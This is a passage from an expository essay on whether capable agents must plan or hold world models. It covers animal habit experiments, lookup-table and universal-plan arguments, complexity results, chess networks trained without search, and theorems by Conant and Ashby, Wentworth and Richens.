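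This is better evidence for a goal than persistence is. The rat's behaviour depends on information about a particular outcome and on how much the rat now wants it, and the rat can combine the two even if it has never experienced them together. But this takes only minimal planning. A machine with one list of what each action produces and another of what each outcome is worth would pass the test without searching through a sequence of actions.

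Later experiments suggest that rats have separate mechanisms for goals and habits. In 1998 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson reported that rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex kept pressing for a devalued food even after moderate training. In 2004 Henry Yin and colleagues found the opposite effect from damage to part of the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. These rats still pressed less for a devalued food after the long training that normally produces a habit. Long practice therefore seems to let another mechanism take over without erasing the knowledge of what pressing produces.

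The effect of practice is less clear in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that all five of their attempts to make people insensitive to devaluation through extra training had failed.

### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a task that requires people to think one step ahead. A participant first chooses between two symbols on a screen, and the choice leads to one of two further pairs of symbols. The left symbol leads to pair A 70 per cent of the time and to pair B the other 30 per cent. The right symbol has the opposite odds. The participant then picks a symbol from the new pair and either wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning change slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

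The informative trials are those on which something unusual happens. Suppose someone chooses left, arrives at pair B by the rare route, and wins. A learner that simply repeats rewarded actions will be more likely to choose left again. A learner that knows how the task works will be more likely to switch to the right, because that is the best way to get back to B. It can value the left symbol as follows:

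value of left = 0.7 × best chance in A + 0.3 × best chance in B

If the best chances of a reward are 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B, left is worth 0.46 and right is worth 0.54. If the win after choosing left raises the estimate for B to 0.7, left rises to 0.49 and right rises to 0.61, which increases right's advantage.

The 17 participants, who each completed 201 trials, used both strategies. They tended to repeat choices that had led to a win, but less so when the win had followed a rare route. Daw's team fitted a formula that combined the two kinds of value, with a weight *w* of 0 for someone who only repeated rewarded choices and 1 for someone who relied only on the structure of the task. The median weight was 0.39. Brain scans showed signs of both kinds of learning in the ventral striatum, a region researchers had mostly associated with learning from reward alone.

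Later work makes it harder to treat this number as a measure of how much people plan. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that participants who received much fuller instructions relied almost entirely on the structure of the task, so some of the apparent habit may have come from people who had misunderstood the task. Thomas Akam and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that a simple rule, such as choosing left after a win in A and right after a win in B, can look like planning. Someone could learn this rule through long practice and then follow it without predicting anything. People who have had the task explained to them and played only a couple of hundred rounds have had less chance to learn the rule, so planning is more plausible for them than for an animal trained over months.

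### Is planning itself a habit?

A more radical view is that human planning over weeks or years is a collection of habits learned from other people. Many students start choosing a university near the end of school because the people around them do, not because they have compared the possible courses of their lives. Someone who orders a cake a week before a party may also have picked up the custom from others. On this view, such habits look goal-directed because the ones that survived are those that worked. They brought people success and status, so others copied them.

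The argument for this view is that it is hard for the brain to learn from experience which action caused a benefit when the benefit arrives a week later, after hundreds of other actions. Copying someone else avoids this problem. In 1988, Agre and Chapman suggested a related idea, that people's ability to plan grows out of using language to cooperate, and that using one's own plan is much like following another person's instructions.

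But people can also decide what to do without trial and error or imitation. A person who reads that a bakery needs a week's notice can work out from the date of the party when to order the cake, even if they have never ordered one or seen anyone else do it. Whether someone orders a cake out of habit or to achieve a goal could be tested in the same way as the rats' lever pressing. If the guest of honour develops an allergy to nuts, someone acting out of habit might order the usual almond cake, while someone acting on a represented goal would choose a different one. People often make such adjustments, and it is hard to believe they have learned a separate custom for each.

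The experiments are also hard to explain on this view. Participants in Daw's experiment used the structure of the task, even though no culture has a custom for its symbols. The rats combined what they knew about levers with what they had learned about pellets, without copying other rats. These experiments involve only one or two steps, though, so planning over months may still depend heavily on methods people learn from one another, such as calendars, budgets and lists.

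Planning learned from others could still be real planning. Children learn long division from their teachers and can use it to divide numbers that no teacher has shown them. Similarly, someone may learn from others to list the options, imagine how each would turn out and choose the best. If that person applies the method to a new problem and acts on the result, they are planning.

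## Can stored or trained responses replace planning?

The table that matches a planner in the five-room parcel building has a counterpart for conversation. *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep those replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types its second line. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

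Like Aunt Bertha, Block's machine could talk someone through a kitchen fire, but it would only be matching sentences to stored replies. Block said that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers had thought of every clever reply. He argued that the same method would work for a robot whose senses could distinguish only a finite number of inputs. So no behaviour over a limited time logically implies that a machine plans.

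Block assumed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. This didn't affect his argument, because he only wanted to refute a definition of intelligence, but size and response time matter for real machines.

Newell and Simon, who helped make GPS, held that the task of intelligence is to avert this kind of explosion. Block replied that people may not avoid it either, but only postpone it long enough to get by. Planners may also only postpone it, because the number of action sequences they might have to search grows exponentially with the plan's length.

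### Universal plans

A few years later, the AI researcher Marcel Schoppers proposed a practical way to control robots, a *universal plan* that stores a response for every situation (*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, 1987). Suppose a robot is building a tower of blocks and a baby keeps knocking it over. An ordinary plan fails the first time this happens, but a robot with a universal plan looks up the stored response to the new situation and carries on. A planning program generates the universal plan beforehand, much as Kaelbling's compiler turned goals into circuits. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), Schoppers described the method as using more memory to save time.

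Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected in 1989 that the memory would grow exponentially. Suppose a robot has *n* sensors that are each on or off, and decides only whether to act. It can meet 2ⁿ situations, and the answer in each is yes or no, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible universal plans. Engineers can wire a circuit of *g* logic gates in at most this many ways:

16^*g* · (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1)

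Each gate in a circuit is one of 16 types, and each of its two inputs comes from a sensor or a gate. With n sensors, there must be at least 2^(2ⁿ) possible circuits to cover all the universal plans. To reach that number, each circuit needs about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 15 billion for 40.

The parcel robot's table grows in a similar way. Suppose the robot serves ten rooms and has five parcels. The robot is in one of the rooms, and each parcel is in a room or on the robot, so the number of situations is:

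10 × 11⁵ = 1,610,510

If each of five parcels can have any of ten addresses, there are 100,000 possible delivery orders. A table that covers all of them needs about 160 billion entries, which would fit on a large disk at one byte per entry. With ten parcels, the table would need 16 billion times as many.

Yet a few lines of code can do the same job:

1. If you are carrying a parcel addressed to this room, put it down.
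2. Otherwise, if you are carrying anything, go one room closer to the address of the lowest-numbered parcel you have.
3. Otherwise, if a parcel in this room belongs elsewhere, pick it up.
4. Otherwise, go one room closer to the lowest-numbered parcel that is in the wrong room. If there is none, stop.

To go "one room closer", the robot needs a list of which door to take from each room to get to each other room. This list has 90 entries, however many parcels there are. The robot reads addresses, so it has explicit goals, but it never compares the results of possible actions.

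Chapman replied that Ginsberg's counting argument applies to arbitrary functions, so it would also show that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Real tasks have structure that a small machine can exploit. Ginsberg had seen part of this difficulty. A computer that runs a planner is also a collection of gates, and he admitted that he exempted it only because people seem able to work out what to do.

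His objection therefore applies only where no short rule works well enough. Suppose heavy crates fill the corridors, and the robot can push them but not pull them. One push into a corner can make a delivery impossible, and whether a push is safe may depend on where every other crate is. The puzzle game Sokoban poses this problem, and nobody knows a short rule that quickly solves every level.

Ginsberg thought that everyday surprises were often like this too. If a baby keeps moving someone's blocks, that person might carry two blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the choice could depend on whose baby it is. But he conceded that a designer could prepare for all reasonably likely events. The machine would then need to plan only when something unlikely happened, or it could do without planning and sometimes fail.

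### What the complexity results rule out

Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) applies it to a simple kind of planning, in which the world is described by a list of facts that are each true or false. Each action can be taken only when certain conditions hold, and it changes some of the facts. The problem is to decide whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal.

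Bylander proved that this problem is *PSPACE-complete*, even if each action has only two conditions and two effects. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size, for example as its square or cube. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A plan can also be exponentially long, so even carrying it out may take too much time.

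The problem becomes easy under severe restrictions. For example, a program can solve it quickly if actions have no conditions. Bylander thought this was the only one of his easy cases that means-ends analysis, the method of GPS, could readily handle. The exact difficulty is still unknown for actions with one condition and one effect, which Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) study in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*.

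Bylander's result applies to every kind of planner, including reactive ones, so it gives no reason to prefer planning to stored responses. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) asked whether universal plans, a form of stored response, could always be small, fast and complete. They counted a plan as small and fast if its memory and the time it takes to choose an action grow only polynomially, and as complete if it reaches the goal from every situation where the goal is achievable.

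They proved that some planning problems have no universal plan with all three properties, unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. This hierarchy is a series of classes of problems, each apparently harder than the one before. It would collapse if every class after a certain one were no harder than that class. Most computer scientists expect that it does not collapse, but nobody has proved this.

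The proof turns logic puzzles into planning problems. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver must choose values for the letters that satisfy every clause. In the planning version, some actions set a letter to true or false, and others tick off a clause that those values satisfy. All puzzles with *n* letters share the same actions and goal, and differ only in their starting situation. No solution needs more than 8*n*³ + 2*n* actions. A small, fast and complete universal plan would therefore solve every puzzle quickly by choosing one action after another. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton had already shown that this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

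Completeness is easy to combine with either speed or small size. A huge table is fast and complete. A small program can also be complete if it makes a whole plan before every move, takes the first step and then plans again, but this may be extremely slow. The program must find a *shortest* plan each time. Otherwise, a parcel robot in the hall might choose a roundabout route through the library, then choose an equally roundabout route back through the hall, and keep moving between the two forever.

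The theorem also limits planners. A planner that always answers quickly is itself a small, fast way of choosing actions, so it must fail on some solvable problems. But a planner can use extra time to do better, while a table gives the same answer however long it has. Ginsberg suggested that this ability to do better by thinking for longer might be the difference between cognitive and noncognitive behaviour.

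These results concern the hardest possible problems and how difficulty grows as problems get bigger, so they don't show that ordinary tasks need a planner. A machine that works in one building, or plays on a board of fixed size, may never meet a problem large enough for the results to matter. It may also not need the best solution. When a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, most people would accept a few extra moves. The robot can always put every block on the table and then build the stacks it wants, but finding the *shortest* sequence of moves is hard. Bart Selman proved in 1994 that, under a similar assumption, no small and fast universal plan can always give the shortest sequence for some block-stacking goals.

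Jonsson and Backstrom presented the first version of their theorem in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, where they warned against reading it too negatively because many interesting classes of problems probably have small, fast universal plans. Finding out whether a real task is more like delivering parcels or pushing crates requires studying the task.

### One pass or many steps

Most language models are *transformers*, networks that pass their whole input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but the number of successive steps depends on the number of layers and doesn't grow with the input. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that, if the numbers inside a transformer have realistic precision, a single pass can solve only problems that a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve.

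Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and gives a long list of swaps. A person can follow the ball by updating its position after each swap. If a widely believed conjecture in circuit complexity is true, no transformer can do this in one pass for lists of every length, though a deeper one can handle longer lists.

Intermediate steps remove this limit. If the model writes down the ball's position after every swap, it has only one update to make in each pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a suitable transformer with a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Training may not find the weights needed to do this, however. Even a polynomial number of steps wouldn't be enough for the hardest of Bylander's planning problems,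 if these are as hard as most computer scientists believe.

Following the ball takes many steps but no planning, because there is nothing to choose. So a language model that needs to write out its reasoning may need to do so only to keep track of things. But search also takes many successive steps, so a model that has to answer in one pass can search much less.

### Chess without search

Chess is a good test of trained responses because nobody knows a short rule for playing it well, and the strongest programs have relied on search for decades. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained transformers to play chess without search. They used 10 million games from the website Lichess, containing 530 million positions. Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches, estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in each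 position. The resulting 15 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict Stockfish's estimates. In a game, it scored each legal move and played the one with the highest score. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against people in fast "blitz" games on Lichess. It also solved difficult puzzles and played well in positions it had never seen. It can't have been using a lookup table, since it had only one parameter for every 56 training examples, and chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions.

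The network's rating against other programs was only about 2300, perhaps partly because programs play on in lost positions where people would resign. It saw only the current position, so it couldn't tell when it was about to draw by repetition. In winning positions it sometimes switched between good moves without finishing the game, so when its top five moves all seemed more than 99 per cent certain to win, the team had Stockfish check this and choose among them.

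*CHSM8* (2026) has since rated Ruoss's networks by testing them against Stockfish at limited strength. The versions with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters were rated 2403, 2584 and 2505 respectively, so the largest was no longer the best. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating as 3652 on a list of computer ratings in April 2026, but the scales differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

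It is also debatable whether these networks play without search. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) counts networks that score every legal move as searching one move deep. These networks compare moves by how well each is likely to turn out, although nothing in their design works out the positions that would follow. A network that names a move directly is a clearer test of play without search. In the paper's experiments, such a network rated 1075, and one that scored each move rated 1294. Training a third network to predict future positions and moves before choosing a move raised the rating to 653 points above the direct network's, without a separate search program. The third network also rated 542 points higher than an agent that ran 100 simulations of a conventional tree search.

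In some chess positions, a trained judgement may be more useful than search. In a *fortress*, for example, the weaker side can keep the stronger side out indefinitely. A search that looks 30 moves ahead may still score the position as a win for the side with more pieces. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network with 240 million parameters found the only move that draws and correctly judged the position drawn.

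These results show that a machine can play very strong chess without searching during the game. They are weaker evidence that strong chess can arise without any planning, because search produced much of what the networks learned. Stockfish's search supplied the training data for Ruoss's networks. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, also learns from search. As *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains, its network learns to match how often a tree search explored each move, so that a single pass gives an approximation of what the search would have preferred. (Whether the network has learned to look ahead internally is a separate matter.)

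A teacher that searches can safely enter a complicated position because it will calculate its way out, but a student that copies the move without searching may then lose. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that the student also reaches positions that differ from those in the teacher's games because it plays worse. The paper's remedy is to let the network play against itself without search and reward it for the results. This trains the network for the way it will play, but it starts with a network that has already learned from search.

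### What search still adds

The effect of search is easiest to see when the network stays the same. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a network with 6.3 million parameters had a rating of 1658 without search and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. On the usual rating scale, this gap of 1,593 points means that the network without search should score about one point in 10,000 games against the same network with search.

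A smaller search improves play by less. In *CHSM8*'s tests, ChessLFM gained about 310 points by searching three moves deep, but took 30 times as long over each move. Search also helps the best networks. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-parameter network that plays without search. It also reports that versions of Leela that combined this kind of network with full search finished ahead of Stockfish in several elite computer tournaments.

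In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how far training can replace search. He trained many networks on small boards of Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides, and varied the amount of training and the amount of search per move. With ten times as much computation in training, a network could reach the same level of play using about one-fifteenth as much computation during the game.

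This makes it possible to calculate when extra training is worth its cost. Suppose training costs *T*, and all the searching the program will ever do costs *S*. Ten times as much training adds 9*T* to the bill and saves 14/15 of *S*. The extra training therefore pays for itself if:

(14/15) *S* > 9*T*, or *S* > 9.6*T*

Longer training makes sense for a company whose program plays millions of games, while more search makes sense for someone who needs one excellent game. The rate at which training can replace search may well be different in chess. If it were the same, replacing a 100,000-fold increase in search would take nearly 20,000 times as much training, and the network might have to be much larger to benefit from the extra training.

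Jones was surprised at first that search could substitute for training so easily, because he had thought search needed much less compute. He explained that a search has to find a good move only in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might meet. This difference matters for the long, unpredictable projects that Soares had in mind. A chess network can train on millions of similar games before anyone relies on it, but a laboratory investigating a new disease may face each decision only once. Trained responses could still guide most of those decisions if the decisions resemble ones made in earlier projects. Where they don't, there is little to train on, and search may need less compute.

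## What do the mathematical results prove?

Experiments with chess networks show what particular machines can do without search, whereas a theorem could cover every machine that meets its conditions, including ones nobody has built. People have cited several theorems as proof that advanced AI must have goals, a world model or a planner, but most of these theorems prove less than that.

### From behaviour to architecture

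In 2019 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture. He said the question wasn't well specified because neither term had a clear meaning. Under one definition he considered, an agent-like architecture has a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. If agent-like behaviour were defined as behaviour that only this architecture can produce, the implication would be trivially true by definition.

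Garrabrant didn't accept a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because someone has to fill in the table, and perhaps only an agent-like process can do that. He also rejected a program that prints every possible table, because picking out a good one might take an agent-like process. His fuller version of the conjecture allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever brought it to someone's attention.

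This version covers Block's conversation machine, whose replies came from its programmers, and the chess networks that learned from Stockfish's search. Evolution is a harder case. Someone asked Garrabrant whether a digger wasp, like the one that kept inspecting her burrow, was part of a larger agent that had searched for good behaviour among her ancestors. He thought his definition should probably include evolution. Another researcher considered an ant colony a counterexample, because evolution produced it and didn't seem much like an agent. If every process that keeps what works counts as a search, a counterexample is hard to imagine.

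A planner in a machine's history also does little to help when the machine gets an address that its table doesn't cover. *Behavior versus structure*, a page of research notes, argues that internal structure matters partly because agent-like behaviour on some inputs may not carry over to others, whereas an agent-like structure would produce it generally.

Alex Altair led a team of six that tried to make the question precise in early 2024. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, proposed the following steps:

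1. Run a large set of policies in many different environments.
2. Keep the policies that perform well.
3. Discard any policy whose description is longer than a certain limit. This removes lookup tables, which need a row for every sequence of observations.
4. Score the structure of each remaining policy from 0, for a lookup table, to 1, for an ideal agent with a world model, a planning module and a representation of what it values.

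The theorem he hopes for would have the form:

structure ≥ 1 − ε (running time, shortfall from ideal performance, length limit)

Ideally, ε would shrink towards zero as the policies ran for longer and came closer to ideal performance. Someone could then calculate how agent-like a trained network must be inside from only its size, running time and performance. Altair stressed that this isn't yet even a conjecture, because nobody has defined the measure of structure. *Agent structure problem*, a page that traces the idea's history, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair would be as excited by a disproof as by a proof.

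The choice of environments matters a great deal, as the parcel robot with a 90-entry list of doors shows. It has a short program and no planner, so steps 2 and 3 would not rule it out if its own building were the only test. Altair's example is mazes without loops, which a machine can always solve by following the left-hand wall. His theorem could hold only if the environments were varied enough that such rules fail, and nobody knows how much variety that takes.

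### The good regulator theorem

The title of an older paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), seems to settle the question for world models. The paper presents a theorem, which concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning that the two have the same structure.

A *regulator* is anything that acts to control an outcome. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) uses the example of a thermostat. The temperature outside varies at random, the thermostat responds to it, and the room's temperature depends on both. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if the outcome has the lowest possible *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable it is. If the room is always at 20 degrees, the entropy is zero.

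Suppose that on cold days the regulator sometimes produces 20 degrees and sometimes 18. It could make the room more predictable by always producing, on cold days, whichever of these temperatures is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state of the system. If two responses both lead to this outcome, using both adds needless complexity, so the simplest such regulator always uses the same one. The state of the system then fully determines the regulator's response, which is all the theorem means by "model".

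John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thought the paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he pointed out that a regulator that only copies its input to its output counts as a model, however complicated the system is. The proof also assumes that the regulator already knows the system's exact state, so it never has to infer that state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) add in *General agents contain world models* that even a regulator that does the same thing in every state can qualify. For example, a thermostat stuck in one position would count as a model of the weather if the room were so well insulated that the weather didn't affect the temperature inside.

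The theorem also defines a good regulator as one that keeps entropy low, which means the outcome is predictable but not necessarily desirable. In the discussion under Wentworth's post, a critic imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that tries to clean them sometimes fails, so the outcome is unpredictable. A regulator that does nothing gets streets that are reliably full of garbage, so by the theorem's standard it is the better regulator. Another reader replied that "good" here means good at keeping the outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby had stated this definition openly. That is a fair defence of the paper, but not of citing it as proof that competent agents need world models.

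Wentworth repaired the theorem in stages, starting with a regulator that has only partial evidence about the system and chooses the response with the best expected result. The simplest such regulator behaves as if it estimated the probability of each state of the system from the evidence, then chose its response from those probabilities alone. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) restates this version. But a machine can behave this way without estimating any probabilities, since an engineer could wire each piece of evidence directly to the right response.

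To get an estimate inside the machine, Wentworth gave it a memory. Suppose the parcel robot tours the building in the morning, looking for blocked doors, and learns the address only in the afternoon. Wentworth's theorem has four conditions:

- The robot always makes the best decision its information allows.
- Some information arrives early, and the robot has to store it until it decides.
- The robot stores as little as possible.
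- The later information can set such varied tasks that any difference in what the robot should believe would change the best decision in at least one of them.

The robot's memory must then be equivalent to the probabilities that the morning's evidence supports. It has to remember the evidence about every door, because the address might require it to go through any of them. It also stores as little as possible, so it can't remember the colour of the walls as well.

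Unlike the original, this theorem proves something about what a machine contains. But it has strict conditions that real networks don't meet, because they make mistakes and keep information they don't need. Readers suggested applying it to neural networks by treating the training data as the early information and the weights as the memory. Wentworth expected this to work for most designs, but only if someone carefully worked out which part of each network played which role.

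### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about agents that can achieve many different goals. The agent doesn't have to make perfect decisions or have a minimal memory.

The agent's world has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities to within some error.

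The simplest goals are to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, called subgoals, which the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

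The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, so it receives the goal as an input. It has a maximum failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth *n*:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If the best possible policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time.

The theorem states that such an agent's policy determines an estimate *P̂* of every probability in its world, with an error of at most:

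| *P̂* − *P* | ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a certain state, so *P* is 0.5. For a perfect agent with goals up to depth 51, the error is at most √(0.5 / 50), or 0.10. For an agent with a δ of 0.5 and goals up to depth 201, it is at most √(0.5 / 100), or 0.07. The second agent may succeed only half as often as a perfect agent, but its policy must contain a slightly more accurate model because its goals are longer. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate must still have a model accurate to 0.10 if its goals go up to depth 501.

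The agent can still be ignorant of rare events. If *P* is 0.01, the error bound for the perfect agent at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that this agent treats the event as impossible.

### How to read a probability from a choice

The proof describes a procedure for extracting the probabilities. Suppose the building has a sticky door that opens on 30 per cent of pushes. A researcher gives the parcel robot a goal with two alternatives. It can turn left and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens *at most k* times. Or it can turn right and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens *more than k* times. The robot's first turn shows which alternative it is trying to achieve. The researcher repeats the question with different values of *k*:

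| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* openings | A perfect robot turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Right |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The robot switches when *k* reaches 3, and 3 divided by 10 gives an estimate of 0.3. This exact match is partly luck, because a perfect robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. More pushes would narrow the range.

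A robot with a δ of 0.5 has more freedom. It may choose the worse alternative if that has at least half the chance of the better one. This is the case when *k* is 2 or 3, but not when *k* is 1 or 4, because 15 per cent is less than half of 85. Its switch can therefore come at 2, 3 or 4, and the estimate will be between 0.2 and 0.4.

The researcher can reconstruct the whole model by asking similar questions about every state, action and result. Unlike a probe, this procedure doesn't need access to the network's activations. The agent also has to be competent only at goals like these, not at every goal of the same depth. Each push adds two subgoals (push the door, then get the right result) and the first turn adds one more, so ten pushes require a depth of 21.

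Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then queried them with goals of depth up to 600. At depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the procedure still recovered a fairly accurate model.

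However, these agents were model-based, meaning that each learned a model from its experience and used it to decide what to do. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the test is good evidence that it can recover a model an agent already has, but not that a network trained without a model acquires one.

### Immediate goals need no model

The theorem requires goals with more than one subgoal. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent can have a policy that reveals nothing about the probabilities if all its goals are about the very next state.

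If every action in a world has the same results, any choice is as good as any other for reaching a particular next state, so every policy is perfect, whatever the probabilities are. A researcher who sees only an agent's choices can't rule out that the agent lives in such a world, and so can't put any limit on the probabilities. More generally, an agent with immediate goals needs only a table of the actions most likely to work, and doesn't need to know how likely they are to work.

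The result is consistent with the reactive machines of the 1980s, which did well at tasks where the current situation was enough to determine the right move. But an agent can have long-term effects while pursuing only immediate goals. If someone else sets the next goal after every step, as Soares's critics suggested, the agent may not need a world model, but whoever sets the goals probably does.

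### Chance and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed both assumptions.

For agents that can act at random, δ must be below one half. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the robot's two alternatives will always succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices provide no information about the door. An agent with a failure rate below one half has to favour the likelier alternative whenever the two likelihoods differ enough. Cifuentes's bound on the error is weaker than the original. For a perfect agent with a *P* of 0.5 and goals of depth 51, it is about 0.18, compared with 0.10.

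Cifuentes also found simpler questions for agents that don't act at random. The original proof uses goals with a huge number of alternatives, because the door can open three times in ten pushes in 120 different orders. He needs only two alternatives at a time, such as "the door opens once" or "the door stays shut four times in a row". If each push has a 30 per cent chance of opening the door, the chance that it stays shut is 34 per cent for three pushes and 24 per cent for four. A perfect robot therefore chooses "stays shut" over "opens once" when the alternative is three pushes, but not when it is four. These two choices show that the door's chance of opening on each push is between 28 and 32 per cent.

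His result for hidden states is stranger, because it applies even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof hardly require the agent to find its way around. It has no deadline, so it can move at random until it happens to push the door enough times, and it may not realise that it has achieved the goal. Its only intelligent decision is the first one, when it has to know the odds to choose the likelier alternative.

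Cifuentes points out two ways the result might fail. If the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the true state of the world, an agent that always observes the same thing could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. Adding a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false, because moving at random would no longer be the best policy. Both changes would make the setting more realistic, so it is still unclear how much a practical agent with limited senses must know.

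### What the world-model theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues state clearly that they proved the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, suppose a perfect planner filled in a lookup table with the best action for every goal and every history up to a certain length. A researcher could extract the same probability for the sticky door from the table's entries, even though choosing an action from the table requires only a lookup. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether an agent is a planner or a table that a planner produced.

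The model may not be very explicit by Kirsh's criterion either, because extracting each probability takes a series of questions and some arithmetic. Some other part of the network might hold the same information in a more usable form, but the theorem doesn't imply this, and only tests on the network's internals could show it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues goals the researcher supplies as inputs, so it gives no reason to expect that a general agent will have a goal of its own. Pursuing a supplied goal is the kind of wanting that Christiano thought people could control with a prompt.

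The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can never make a mistake that it can't undo. This excludes some of the environments where planning seems most useful. For example, a robot that pushes heavy crates can make irreversible mistakes. It may need a better model because experimenting is risky, but the theorem doesn't prove that it does.

The theorem also doesn't apply to machines with only a few fixed purposes. Richens and colleagues offer it as an answer to Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. Brooks's robots wandered and explored, but they aren't counterexamples because nobody could give them an arbitrary sequence of subgoals. For the same reason, the theorem might not apply to a machine that did one valuable job extremely well.

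Within these limits, the result rules out a shortcut that some researchers had hoped for, in which an agent becomes competent at a wide range of long goals without learning how its world works. It also implies that an agent can't reliably achieve long goals in a domain whose workings it can't learn. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents, and see this as a reason to build world models into agents explicitly. But model-free training could still produce general agents if the network learned a world model during training.

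In an earlier paper, published in 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt studied agents that adapt to changes in their world instead of to new goals. They proved that an agent which adapts to enough changes must have learned a *causal* model. This takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar circumstances. Suppose a light in the workshop comes on whenever the door unlocks. To plan a delivery, the robot needs to know only how often its actions are followed by both events. If an electrician removes the bulb, the robot also needs to know whether the light was controlling the lock.

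### Theorems that ascribe goals

Another group of theorems starts from an agent's preferences and ends with something that looks like a goal. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between gambles with known probabilities. They assumed that its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, it prefers one of them or is indifferent.
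- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both are mixed in the same way with a third gamble.

They proved that one can then assign a number, or *utility*, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

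expected utility = Σ (probability of outcome × utility of outcome)

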